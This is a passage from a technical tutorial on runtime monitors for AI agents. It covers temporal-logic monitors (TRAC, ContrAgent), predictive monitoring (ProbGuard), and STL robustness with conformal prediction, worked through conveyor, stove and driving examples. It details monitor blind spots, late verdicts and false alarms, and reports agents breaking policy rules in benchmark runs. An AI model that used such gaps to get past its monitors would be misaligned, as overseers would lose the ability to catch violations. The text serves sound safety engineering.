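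For the run above, the verdict on `(not start) U cell_cleared` is "satisfied" at 0 seconds. This verdict is correct, and monitoring of the formula can stop then, ten seconds before the gate opens. The formula covers only the time before the first confirmation, so it cannot replace R2.

Bauer and colleagues turn a formula into a monitor in five steps:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation, "not φ".
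2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This kind of automaton reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often.
3. For each state, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. Discard the states from which it could not.
4. Make both automata deterministic, so that every entry leads to exactly one next state.
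5. Run the two side by side as a single machine, and merge states that behave identically.

The verdict is "violated" if the automaton for φ reaches a dead end, because no continuation can then satisfy φ. It is "satisfied" if the automaton for "not φ" reaches a dead end, because no continuation can then break φ. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided". For the conveyor formula, the finished machine has three states, one for each verdict, and never leaves "satisfied" or "violated".

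### Why the verdict on R4 comes too late

The machine reports each verdict at the first entry that determines it, so no other correct monitor for the same formula can report it earlier. The verdict can still come too late to prevent harm.

R4 is such a case. If the belt keeps running, the verdict stays "undecided" until a full second after the gate opens. A better algorithm would not reach a verdict sooner, because the rule has not been broken until then.

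A monitor could report a violation earlier if it included facts about the machine. For example, if the belt takes 0.4 seconds to stop after the power goes off, and the power is still on after 0.7 seconds, the belt can't stop by the one-second deadline. The monitor can then report the violation 0.3 seconds before the deadline.

R2 avoids this problem because the monitor reaches its verdict when the agent proposes to start the belt, before the belt moves, so software that can hold back the command can still prevent harm. In general, a monitor can check a rule that makes an action depend on the past in time to stop that action, but if a rule requires a later reaction, the monitor can detect a violation only after the reaction has failed to occur.

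### Rules that no finite trace can decide

Without its time limit, R4 becomes

```
G((running and gate_open) → F stopped)
```

and no monitor can ever report that it has been broken. However long the belt has been running with the gate open, it might stop in the next second. No monitor can report that the rule has been satisfied either, because somebody might open the gate again tomorrow.

Bauer and colleagues use the simpler formula `G F p`, which requires p to occur infinitely often. For example, `G F scan_clear` requires infinitely many scans that find the cell clear. No finite trace can prove or disprove this, because clear scans could always stop or resume later. The construction above therefore turns such a formula into a machine with a single state, "undecided". A formula is *monitorable* if, after every finite trace, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. R1 to R4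 are all monitorable, because a single bad start or missed deadline violates them.

Engineers often write unmonitorable rules. Bauer and colleagues ran their construction on 97 formulas from a published collection of software specifications, and 43 produced the one-state machine. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, which somebody has to choose.

Another remedy relies on the fact that an agent's session ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces and adds two provisional verdicts. Suppose an agent has to send a confirmation after every refund. After a refund, the rule is "currently violated", and once the agent sends the confirmation, it is "currently satisfied". At the end of the session, the paper's tool, ContrAgent, reminds the agent of any missing confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send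 it, the provisional verdict becomes final.

This works well for refunds, where a late confirmation does little harm, but it doesn't work for R4, because the end of the shift is too late to stop the belt. It also changes what some formulas mean. On a finite trace, `G F scan_clear` requires only that the last entry contain a clear scan.

### How large the automaton can get

Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can increase it exponentially again. In the worst case, a formula of length n produces on the order of 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Some formulas require a deterministic automaton of that size.

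Typical formulas produce much smaller monitors. The other 54 formulas in the collection produced monitors with about as many states as the formula had symbols. An engineer with forty rules should still build forty small monitors instead of joining the rules into one long formula, because each added rule can multiply the size of the combined monitor. Separate monitors also show which rule the agent broke.

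For many formulas, the automaton is unnecessary. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, evaluate the formula directly on the trace, in time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula. This gives the right verdict as long as the trace itself always contains the evidence of a violation. They show how a badly written formula can fail this condition. In conveyor terms, compare these two rules, where X means "at the next entry":

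```
G(not start)
G(not start or (X gate_closed and X not gate_closed))
```

The two rules mean the same thing, because the gate cannot be both closed and not closed. A monitor can decide the shorter one as soon as the agent starts the belt, but evaluating the longer one directly also requires the next entry, so the verdict comes one entry late.

Brunello and colleagues prove that this delay cannot occur on finite traces if the formula consists of G followed by operators that refer only to the past. R1 and R2 have this form. R3 would too without its time limit, but the proof doesn't cover time limits. Every LTL rule that a finite trace can break has an equivalent in this form, although the equivalent may be much longer.

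Evaluating the whole trace again after each new entry means processing about half a million entries in total by the time the trace reaches 1,000. The recursion for "since" avoids this repetition by storing the previous results. For an agent that makes a few hundred tool calls, either method takes a tiny fraction of the time the language model needs to choose its actions.

### Rewriting the formula as the trace grows

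Alamdari and colleagues use a third construction, called *progression*, in their monitor TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). After each entry, TRAC replaces the formula with a new one that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The main rewriting rules are:

```
prg(p)       = true if p holds now, otherwise false
prg(A and B) = prg(A) and prg(B)
prg(X A)     = A
prg(G A)     = prg(A) and G A
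prg(F A)     = prg(A) or F A
prg(A U B)   = prg(B) or (prg(A) and (A U B))
```

The rule for "until" is the recursion for "since" reversed in time. The monitor evaluates "since" by looking up a stored value, whereas progression handles "until" by carrying the formula `A U B` forward to the next entry.

TRAC's formulas contain only future operators, so R2 has to be rewritten. This takes one more operator, "weak until". A W B means that A holds until B does, or forever if B never comes, and its rewriting rule has the same form as the one for "until". With C as an abbreviation, R2 becomes:

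```
C  = (not start) W cell_cleared
R2 = C and G(gate_open → C)
```

In words, there may be no start until somebody has confirmed that the cell is empty, and the same applies afresh each time the gate opens. On the run from the beginning of this section, progression gives:

| Time | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| | Before the first entry | C and G(`gate_open` → C) |
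| 0 s | Cell cleared | G(`gate_open` → C) |
| 10 s | Gate opens | C and G(`gate_open` → C) |
| 14 s | Gate closes | C and G(`gate_open` → C) |
| 20 s | Start proposed | False |

When the formula reduces to "false", TRAC reports a violation. The intermediate formulas can serve as reminders. From 10 seconds on, C is part of the requirement again, and a person can read it as "do not start until somebody confirms that the cell is empty". TRAC's predictive extension puts such reminders into the agent's prompt. To explain the verdict, TRAC also records every entry that changes the formula, here those at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. Because TRAC never builds an automaton, an engineer can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything.

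In return, progression sometimes misses a verdict that an automaton would give. Suppose one engineer requires that the belt eventually starts and another that it never does:

```
F start and G(not start)
```

No trace can satisfy both, so an automaton would report a violation before the first entry, but progression leaves the formula unchanged until somebody starts the belt. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. ContrAgent also uses progression, and Xiao and colleagues likewise note that it can report a violation late. ContrAgent's checks add 0.16 milliseconds per tool call on a laptop.

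Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are *sound*, meaning that no continuation of the run can satisfy a rule reported as "violated" or break one reported as "satisfied". The theorem assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one.

### What happens after a violation

Suppose a worker then confirms at 30 seconds that the cell is empty, and the agent proposes another start at 35 seconds. This start is fine, but because R2 begins with G, the bad proposal at 20 seconds permanently violated R2, even if something blocked the belt from moving.

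Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that software which blocks actions whenever a monitor is in a violated state will block every later request, including valid ones. He separates the record of what the agent attempted, which should keep the violation, from the check on whether the current request is allowed. For R2, that check uses the stored value of `gate_closed S cell_cleared`, which becomes true again at 30 seconds, so the second start can go ahead.

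A variant of TRAC counts repeated violations by restoring the original formula after each final verdict. However, Ferrando points out that resetting a monitor can erase history that later decisions need. For example, if a rule allows one payment per invoice and the monitor resets after the second payment, it will treat the third payment as the first.

### Language models as judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared this resetting variant with language models that read a whole log and judge it. TRAC did better, even when small models supplied its labels, but the scoring favoured it because the reference answers came from TRAC itself, run on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge also lost points whenever it interpreted an English rule differently from the formula.

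Their second experiment is more convincing because the correct answers did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a log. They generated random traces in which each step named an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. The models had to decide whether event A occurred at some point and event B at some later point:

```
F(A and X F B)
```

The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps, and half of the traces satisfied the rule. Smaller models began to make more mistakes at a gap of about ten steps and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule, but their accuracy also fell with longer gaps when the rule was a branching tree with 16 possible sequences of events.

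Accuracy also fell when a model had to check up to 20 rules at once or when each step described more objects. Neither more precise English nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped.

The paper lists seven models for all its experiments: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may handle much longer gaps. The traces also became longer as the gaps grew, so some of the decline may come from the amount of text rather than the distance between events. The models had to answer without tools. A model that can run code could write a short script to check the trace, which amounts to building a monitor.

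A monitor's accuracy does not depend on the length of the gap. The monitor stores the value of "since" in one bit, and updating that bit takes the same amount of work after a thousand steps as after ten.

### Rules that check one call at a time

Many existing safeguards for agents have no temporal logic. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a well-known example. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, a rule combines a triggering event, conditions on the current context, and an action to take if the conditions hold. R1 fits this pattern because it checks `person_inside` when the agent calls `start` and blocks the call if the value is true. On the run above, such a rule permits the start at 20 seconds.

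To enforce R2 this way, an engineer has to supply the history, for example with the kind of flag described earlier. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that some AgentSpec rules take history into account, and that a determined programmer could express more. They object that each application then needs its own bookkeeping code, which is hard to check and reuse.

How much this matters depends on how many of an application's rules involve history. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, against 37 rules from its written policies. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of service, but it never completed a task all four times without breaking a rule at least once. However, the rule it broke most often, in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, forbids writing to the customer and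 calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor can catch that by checking a single turn, without temporal logic.

### Choosing a logic

The simplest logic that can express the rule is usually the best choice. A richer logic can express more rules, but the monitor has to store more and the engineer has more chances to make mistakes.

| The rule depends on | Example | Suitable language | What the monitor stores |
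|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Nobody is inside | If-statement | Nothing |
| The order of past events | Gate closed since the cell was cleared | LTL with past operators | One bit per operator |
| The age of an event | Consent from the last 24 hours | MTL | One or more times |
| A later reaction | Belt stops within a second | MTL | Deadlines still running |
| A reaction before the session ends | Confirmation after each refund | LTL for finite traces | The remaining formula |
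| A particular person or object | Payee appears in past transactions | First-order MTL | A table of values |

A monitor can enforce limits on amounts and counts without a richer logic. In ContrAgent, for example, a rule can limit refunds to $42. Ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and passes the result to the temporal formula as a true or false proposition. The same method works for a limit on the number of calls.

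ContrAgent also splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, which together form a *contract*. For the conveyor, the assumption could be that the scanner reports every second, and the guarantee could be R3. If somebody unplugs the scanner and the agent starts the conveyor without a recent scan, the monitor reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

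Different rules for the same agent may need different monitors. Ferrando describes an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. A temporal monitor checks that the agent has approval and a recent backup point before it changes anything, and ordinary code checks the content and destination of the agent's report. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, translates the verdicts from both into a common form, so an engineer can replace one monitor with another without changing the rest of the software.

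Changing the logic cannot make up for missing observations. Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the right answer only if any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same answer. Suppose the conveyor's monitor received button presses, scans and starts, but no gate readings. It could not then distinguish the run above from one in which the gate stayed closed, although R2 permits the start in only one of them. A cautious monitor could reject both starts, but rejecting the permitted one would be a false alarm.

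Discarding entries that seem irrelevant can change a verdict. If a rule requires approval within the last six entries and a filter removes diagnostic messages before they reach the monitor, an old approval appears more recent than it is. A time limit in seconds avoids this if the entries have reliable timestamps.

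## Predicting violations with a model of what the agent will do next

A monitor for R4 can report a violation only after the belt has run for a second with the gate open. To warn earlier, a monitor has to estimate what the agent and its surroundings will do next. This approach, called predictive monitoring, produces a probability instead of a verdict. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability from recordings of the agent's earlier runs. The system, since renamed ProbGuard, condenses those runs into a small statistical model before the agent starts work. An extension of TRAC, the progression-based monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, works without recordings by having the language model generate several possible next steps and checking each against the rules.

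### From recorded runs to a probability

ProbGuard starts from a safety rule and a set of recorded runs. It converts each moment of each run into an *abstract state*, a list of true and false values for the propositions in the rule. Five propositions give at most 32 abstract states. An engineer also specifies which moves between states are possible, and ProbGuard assigns all other moves probability zero.

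The resulting model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. ProbGuard estimates them by counting:

```
P(i → j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)
```

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the number of recorded moves out of i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a possible move that never occurred in the recordings would get probability zero.

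While the agent runs, ProbGuard identifies the current abstract state and computes P_safe, the probability that the chain never reaches a violation from there. It intervenes if P_safe is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. It can stop the agent, call a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

### The unattended stove

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a household agent must never leave the kitchen for a time T or longer while the stove is on. They write their rules in a logic that refers to all possible futures, but this rule also fits the notation used so far:

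```
G(not (stove_on and not agent_in_kitchen and away_too_long))
```

The proposition `away_too_long` becomes true when the agent has been gone for T. Suppose an engineer records 30 runs, each starting with the agent cooking and ending when it turns the stove off or breaks the rule. "Away" means that the stove is on and the agent has been gone for less than T. The counts are invented.

| Move | Recorded | Probability after smoothing |
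|---|---|---|
| Cooking → cooking | 57 | 58/100 |
| Cooking → stove off | 28 | 29/100 |
| Cooking → away | 12 | 13/100 |
| Away → away | 5 | 6/20 |
| Away → cooking | 10 | 11/20 |
| Away → violation | 2 | 3/20 |

Let c be P_safe while the agent is cooking and a be P_safe while it is away. P_safe is 1 once the stove is off and 0 after a violation, so:

```
c = 0.58c + 0.13a + 0.29 × 1
a = 0.30a + 0.55c + 0.15 × 0
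```

The solution is P_safe = c ≈ 0.91 while the agent cooks and P_safe = a ≈ 0.72 once it has left the kitchen. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard does nothing during cooking and intervenes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen. With θ = 0.95, it intervenes at the first moment of every run, including the 28 safe ones. With θ = 0.7, it gives no warning, because P_safe goes straight from 0.72 to 0.

Without smoothing, c would just be the share of recorded runs that stayed safe, 28/30. The chain becomes useful later in a run, when it separates states with different risks. In a chain that Wang and colleagues learned from recorded runs, the probability that the agent would switch on a microwave with a fork inside rose from 4% at the start to 34% once the fork was in the microwave.

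Even a perfect chain would raise many false alarms. If the 34% is right, 66% of interventions at that point interrupt runs that would have stayed safe. In another example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the monitor warns because P_safe is 0.86, below the threshold θ of 0.9. In that case, 86% of such warnings would be false alarms. Intervening there is still worthwhile if it reliably prevents the harm and the harm is more than about seven times as bad as the intervention.

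### Adding a deadline

The chain above gives the same P_safe to an agent that has just left the kitchen and to one whose deadline is near. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown automaton. When a triggering condition becomes true without the required response, the automaton starts counting down from K. The automaton returns to idle if the response arrives in time and otherwise enters a permanent "violation" state. R4 is a rule of this kind, with `running and gate_open` as the trigger and `stopped` as the response.

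ProbGuard pairs every state of the chain with every state of the countdown and computes P_safe for each pair. Suppose the stove rule gives the agent three steps to return, the agent returns with probability 0.5 at each step, and the other probabilities stay the same. With n steps left, P_safe is then (1 − 0.5^n) times its value while cooking.

| State | Steps left to return | P_safe |
|---|---|---|
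| Cooking | | 0.95 |
| Away | 3 | 0.83 |
| Away | 2 | 0.71 |
| Away | 1 | 0.47 |

The agent is as likely to return at the last step as at the first, but it has fewer chances left. With θ = 0.8, the monitor now warns after one step without a return, when the agent still has two steps left to act.

As Wang and colleagues define it, the automaton allows one step too many, because a response at step K + 1 still returns it to idle. One step in their driving tests is 0.1 seconds, which hardly matters for a ten-second deadline but is half the 0.2 seconds that one of their rules allows.

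### Warning times and false alarms in driving

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on the simulator of Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Apollo contains no language model, so these results concern the prediction method and not language-model agents. The seven scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations, and each had its own chain, learned from 30 runs. The warning time runs from when P_safe first falls below θ until the violation.

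| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop at a red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop at a red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop at a red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Avoid a collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Avoid a collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
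| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **Safe runs with a false alarm** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at θ = 0.7, where it also raised an alarm in every safe run. A monitor that raises an alarm on every drive will warn before every crash, often long before, so the lead time at this setting doesn't show that ProbGuard can tell dangerous drives from safe ones.

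At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but two warnings came only 0.01 and 0.34 seconds before the violation. ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate in this setting, so the first warning would arrive after the violation. The second would leave about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than three metres. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the computing load by running the check only every 0.5 to 1 second in some scenarios. At that interval, the whole 0.34 seconds can pass between two checks.

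The first collision scenario, a difficult left turn, shows how the threshold produces this pattern. When the car is moving slowly and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, the chain gives a collision risk of 47%, so P_safe is 0.53. When a vehicle with priority appears, P_safe falls to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm even on the clear road. With 0.5, it raises one only when the other vehicle appears, and with 0.3, only if P_safe falls further. The starting risk is high because the scenario was designed to be dangerous. On ordinary roads, where collisions are rare, a sensible threshold would have to be much closer to 1.

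Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier tool that uses measured quantities such as speed and distance. They conclude that ProbGuard warns earlier, but the result depends on the threshold. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it can't show which tool is better.

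### Stopping or re-prompting a household agent

The second test used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to carry out simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench. ProbGuard again learned each chain from 30 runs, this time with one chain per task. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so the results appear to count a run as completed only if it was also safe. The last two columns below are based on that interpretation.

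| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither | Unsafe share of runs that were unsafe or completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% | 41% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% | 37% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% | 34% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% | 20% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% | 20% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% | 23% |

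Stopping runs at θ = 0.9 reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also reduced completed runs from 59.38% to 10.42%. Much of the safety gain came from stopping nearly all runs. ProbGuard did somewhat better than stopping the same share of runs at random, which would have left about 5% unsafe and 8% completed.

At the two lower thresholds, it barely distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones. With θ = 0.3, 37% of the runs it let through were unsafe, compared with 41% without a monitor.

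Re-prompting worked much better than stopping the agent. ProbGuard added an alert to the agent's prompt with the rule at risk, the current abstract state and the evidence for the prediction. At θ = 0.9, this led to about 27 fewer unsafe runs and 12 fewer completed runs per hundred. The agent could turn off the stove and carry on, so a false alarm no longer ended the task. But re-prompting relies on the agent to respond sensibly, and 14% of runs were still unsafe.

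SafeAgentBench is a poor test of danger that depends on the situation, as it was for RoboSafe, because its instructions already reveal the danger. A chain learned separately for "heat the fork in the microwave" can predict harm because that task usually ends in harm, whatever the state of the kitchen. Learning the chain also requires 30 earlier runs of the same task, some of them harmful, so in practice it needs a simulator.

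ProbGuard adds little delay while the agent runs. Calculating P_safe from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests, but because the chain doesn't change during use, ProbGuard can calculate the value for every state in advance and look it up. The lookup took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and less than 50 milliseconds for a chain with 32 states. Most of the effort goes into recording the runs and writing the code that maps them to abstract states, which took about 200 lines of Python for the household agent and 250 for the car.

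### How many recorded runs are enough

The number of runs required depends on the acceptable error ε and the acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For estimating a single share p, such as the share of runs that stay safe, a standard bound on the number of runs n is:

```
n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − p| − 2ε/3)²]
```

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The right-hand side is then at most 185 for any p. Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving chains would need 185 to 1,016 runs for this accuracy. For the household chains, they consider a stronger guarantee that covers many possible rules at once and requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

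They chose to use 30 runs to test whether a chain learned from little data gives useful warnings, and they do not claim the guarantee for it. The stove example shows how uncertain the estimates are. If 28 of 30 runs stayed safe, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes both 80% and 95% as possible thresholds. The estimate for the "away" state is even less certain. It is based on 12 absences, two of which ended in a violation, and the interval for the risk that an absence ends in one is roughly 5% to 45%. Agents usually visit dangerous states least, so the monitor has the least data about the states where it has to decide.

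Another problem with driving is that tiny errors in the learned probabilities can have large effects. In the learned chains, the car remains in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves have a probability below one in 100,000 per step. Suppose a state leads to a crash with probability 1 in 100,000 per step, leads to safety with the same probability, and otherwise repeats. Half of all runs from that state then crash. If the crash probability per step is really 2 in 100,000, two-thirds of them crash.

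Smoothing can itself cause an error of this kind. If the recorded cars left a state three times, always safely, adding 1 to the counts of safe exits and crashes gives an estimated crash risk of one in five. Wang and colleagues use plain frequencies for the driving chains because, with smoothing, the guarantee would require an impractical number of runs. But plain frequencies assign probability zero to any crash that never occurred in the recordings.

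### When the current state is not enough

If a chain's states leave out something important, adding more recordings will not fix it. In runs A and B from the conveyor example, the propositions at 60 seconds are identical, but in run B the gate has been open since the last confirmation. A chain whose states contain only the current sensor readings assigns the same P_safe to both runs.

An engineer can fix this case by adding the stored value of `gate_closed S cell_cleared` to the abstract state. The countdown automaton does the same for elapsed time. The chain can include any history that a temporal formula can summarize in this way, but each additional true-or-false value can double the number of states and leaves fewer recordings for each state.

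The agent's own history is harder to include. One agent leaves the kitchen to fetch a pan from the next room, and another leaves because it has moved on to a different task and forgotten the stove. The chain gives both agents 0.72 because both are "away", although the first is probably much safer than that and the second much less safe. A language model chooses its next action using everything in its context, including the user's instruction and its own earlier reasoning, and a few propositions do not capture all of that. Wang and colleagues list this among the main threats to their results and note that the sampling guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of propositions.

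The chain's predictions also depend on the world behaving as it did in the recordings, because ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use. If nobody but the agent touched the stove in the recorded runs, the engineer might rule out the move from "stove off, kitchen empty" to "stove on, kitchen empty". The chain would then give that move probability zero, even though a child could turn the knob. Likewise, a chain for the conveyor could reflect how often people usually open the gate, but not that a crew is repairing the machine beside it today.

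The agent changes too. If an operator replaces its language model, the recordings still describe the old agent. A successful intervention also creates a mismatch, because the chain describes an agent that receives no alerts. After an alert makes the agent turn back towards the kitchen, P_safe stays at 0.72 until the agent gets there, so the monitor may repeat the warning.

### Sampling the agent's own next steps

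TRAC's predictive extension avoids several of these problems by using the current agent instead of a model of its past behaviour. At each step it generates m possible continuations, each k steps long, from the agent's full history. It then labels every step, applies progression to the rules, and estimates the risk as a simple share:

```
risk = (continuations in which the rule is broken) / m
```

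TRAC intervenes if the risk reaches a threshold τ, which is an upper limit on danger, whereas ProbGuard's θ is a lower limit on safety. TRAC needs no recordings and doesn't go out of date when the language model is replaced. It could distinguish the agent fetching a pan from the one that forgot the stove, because the continuations start from different histories.

Alamdari and colleagues' general definition allows for new inputs from the environment at every future step, but the algorithm in their appendix sets all of those inputs to empty. Each continuation therefore contains only the agent's own outputs and leaves out any changes in the environment.

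For the conveyor, the sampler can therefore predict some violations of R2 but not others. If the gate has already opened and the agent is likely to start the belt within the next few steps, many continuations will contain `start`, and TRAC can warn in advance. If the cell is clear now and somebody is about to open the gate, no continuation will contain the opening, so the estimated risk does not rise. R4 is an extreme case because its trigger is an event that the agent does not cause.

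In a sampled continuation, the agent also receives no results from its actions. Suppose it plans to scan the cell and start the belt only if the scan finds nobody. The model has to continue without the scan result or generate a made-up one. It may start the belt in the sample when it would have waited in reality, which produces a false alarm, or it may generate a clear scan and hide a real danger.

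The labelling function then has to assign truth values to propositions in a step with no input. If it treats every unreported proposition as false, R1 passes every start, as it does when the scanner is unplugged, and R2 reports a violation on every start. Carrying the last known values forward amounts to assuming that nothing in the room changes, which is reasonable for a parked truck but not for a person near a gate. A simulator could supply the missing inputs, but somebody would have to build one that predicts what people will do.

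### What TRAC's interventions achieved

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in text-based environments for delivering packages, cooking and mixing paint, with a horizon of three steps and 40 runs per method. Most of the rules concern the agent's own choices, such as delivering package 3 before package 2, looking around after entering a room, and leaving the yellow paint alone. A sampler that omits changes in the world is at little disadvantage on such rules, so the experiments do not test how well it predicts danger from outside events.

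They compared three interventions:

| Intervention | What TRAC does |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations |
| Targeted reminder | Adds the part of the rule that remains to be satisfied to the prompt, in plain English |
| Model substitution | Takes the action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules and past actions but not the task |

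For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the violation rate, and task performance did not fall significantly. No single intervention was best everywhere. A reduction in one combination would be weak evidence, since at least one of three useless interventions would have a lower rate than the baseline about three-quarters of the time by chance. Reductions in every combination are better evidence, but an operator still has little basis for choosing an intervention beforehand.

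The baseline agents already received all the rules at every step, so stating the rules does not explain the improvement. However, no comparison agent received the targeted reminder or the substitute model at every step regardless of risk, so the experiments do not show how much the prediction itself contributed. The ProbGuard test has the same gap, because it includes no agent that receives safety alerts without a chain to trigger them.

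Sampling is also slow and imprecise. Five continuations of three steps require the language model to generate 15 extra actions before each real one. If an action takes ten seconds to generate, this adds 30 seconds even when the five continuations run in parallel. Five samples also easily miss a rare danger, because a violation that occurs in one continuation out of 20 will be absent from all five 77% of the time. Alamdari and colleagues drew their samples at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the agent's real actions. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more varied, which brings out more unusual behaviour, but the share of samples with a violation then reflects the risk of a more erratic agent than the one running.

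The short horizon also limits how early the sampler can warn. If an agent is allowed to leave the stove unattended for ten steps, a sampler that looks three steps ahead cannot predict a violation until the stove has been unattended for about seven. ProbGuard avoids this limit because it calculates the probability of ever reaching a violation, and its chain includes any changes in the world that occurred in the recordings.

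## Predicting violations from measured signals

ProbGuard's Markov chain works with true and false values. If a rule requires a cart to stay more than 1 metre from people, carts 1.1 metres and 5 metres away are in the same abstract state, although the first is much closer to breaking the rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measurement and compares it with a threshold, so a monitor can calculate the margin, called *robustness*, by which a run satisfies or violates a rule. The monitor can then use forecasts of the measurements to forecast the margin, and use errors in past forecasts to estimate how much of that margin to trust.

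### Calculating the margin

Write ρ(A, t) for the robustness of rule A at time t. For the operators needed here, the definitions are:

```
ρ(x > c, t)     = x(t) − c
ρ(x < c, t)     = c − x(t)
ρ(A and B, t)   = min( ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t) )
ρ(G[a,b] A, t)  = smallest ρ(A, s) for s between t+a and t+b
ρ(F[a,b] A, t)  = largest ρ(A, s) for s between t+a and t+b
```

A rule's robustness is positive if the run satisfies the rule, negative if the run violates it, and zero on the borderline. The robustness of an "and" is the lower of its two halves' values. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

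Suppose the maintenance agent also drives a cart that brings tools to the conveyor cell, and the cart measures its distance to the nearest person once a second.

| Time | Distance | Distance minus 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 s | 2.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 2 s | 1.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 s | 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 s | 1.9 m | 0.9 m |

The rule `G[0,4s](distance > 1)` has a robustness of 0.4 m, the smallest value in the last column. Even if every reading were wrong by less than 0.4 m, the cart would still have been more than 1 m away at all five moments, though it may have come closer between readings. If the cart also has to come within 1.5 m to hand over a tool, the second rule is `F[0,4s](distance < 1.5)`. Its robustness is 0.1 m, from the reading at 3 seconds, and the two rules combined also have a robustness of 0.1 m.

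A long "always" rule makes a poor display for an operator because its value can never recover. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 seconds but exceeds the limit from 20 to 35 seconds and again from 40 to 45 seconds. The usual monitor tracks the best robustness that the run can still achieve. This value falls to −5 when the speed peaks at 30 seconds and stays there, so the monitor shows neither the recovery nor the second violation. Their alternative also reports how close the current moment is to causing a violation. A simpler remedy is to make the rule cover only the last few seconds, so that old readings no longer affect its value.

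### From a forecast to a warning

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, turn a forecast into a warning with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction is a method for putting an error margin on any forecaster, including a neural network, by looking at its errors on runs that it was not trained on. The procedure has two parts. An engineer carries out the first before the system goes into use:

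1. Record n calibration runs.
2. At a fixed point in each run, forecast the rest of the trajectory and calculate the robustness of the forecast.
3. Subtract the robustness that the run actually had. A positive result means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort the n results from smallest to largest, and let C be the one with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean "round up".

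During use, the monitor forecasts the current run, calculates the robustness and subtracts C. It warns if the result is not positive.

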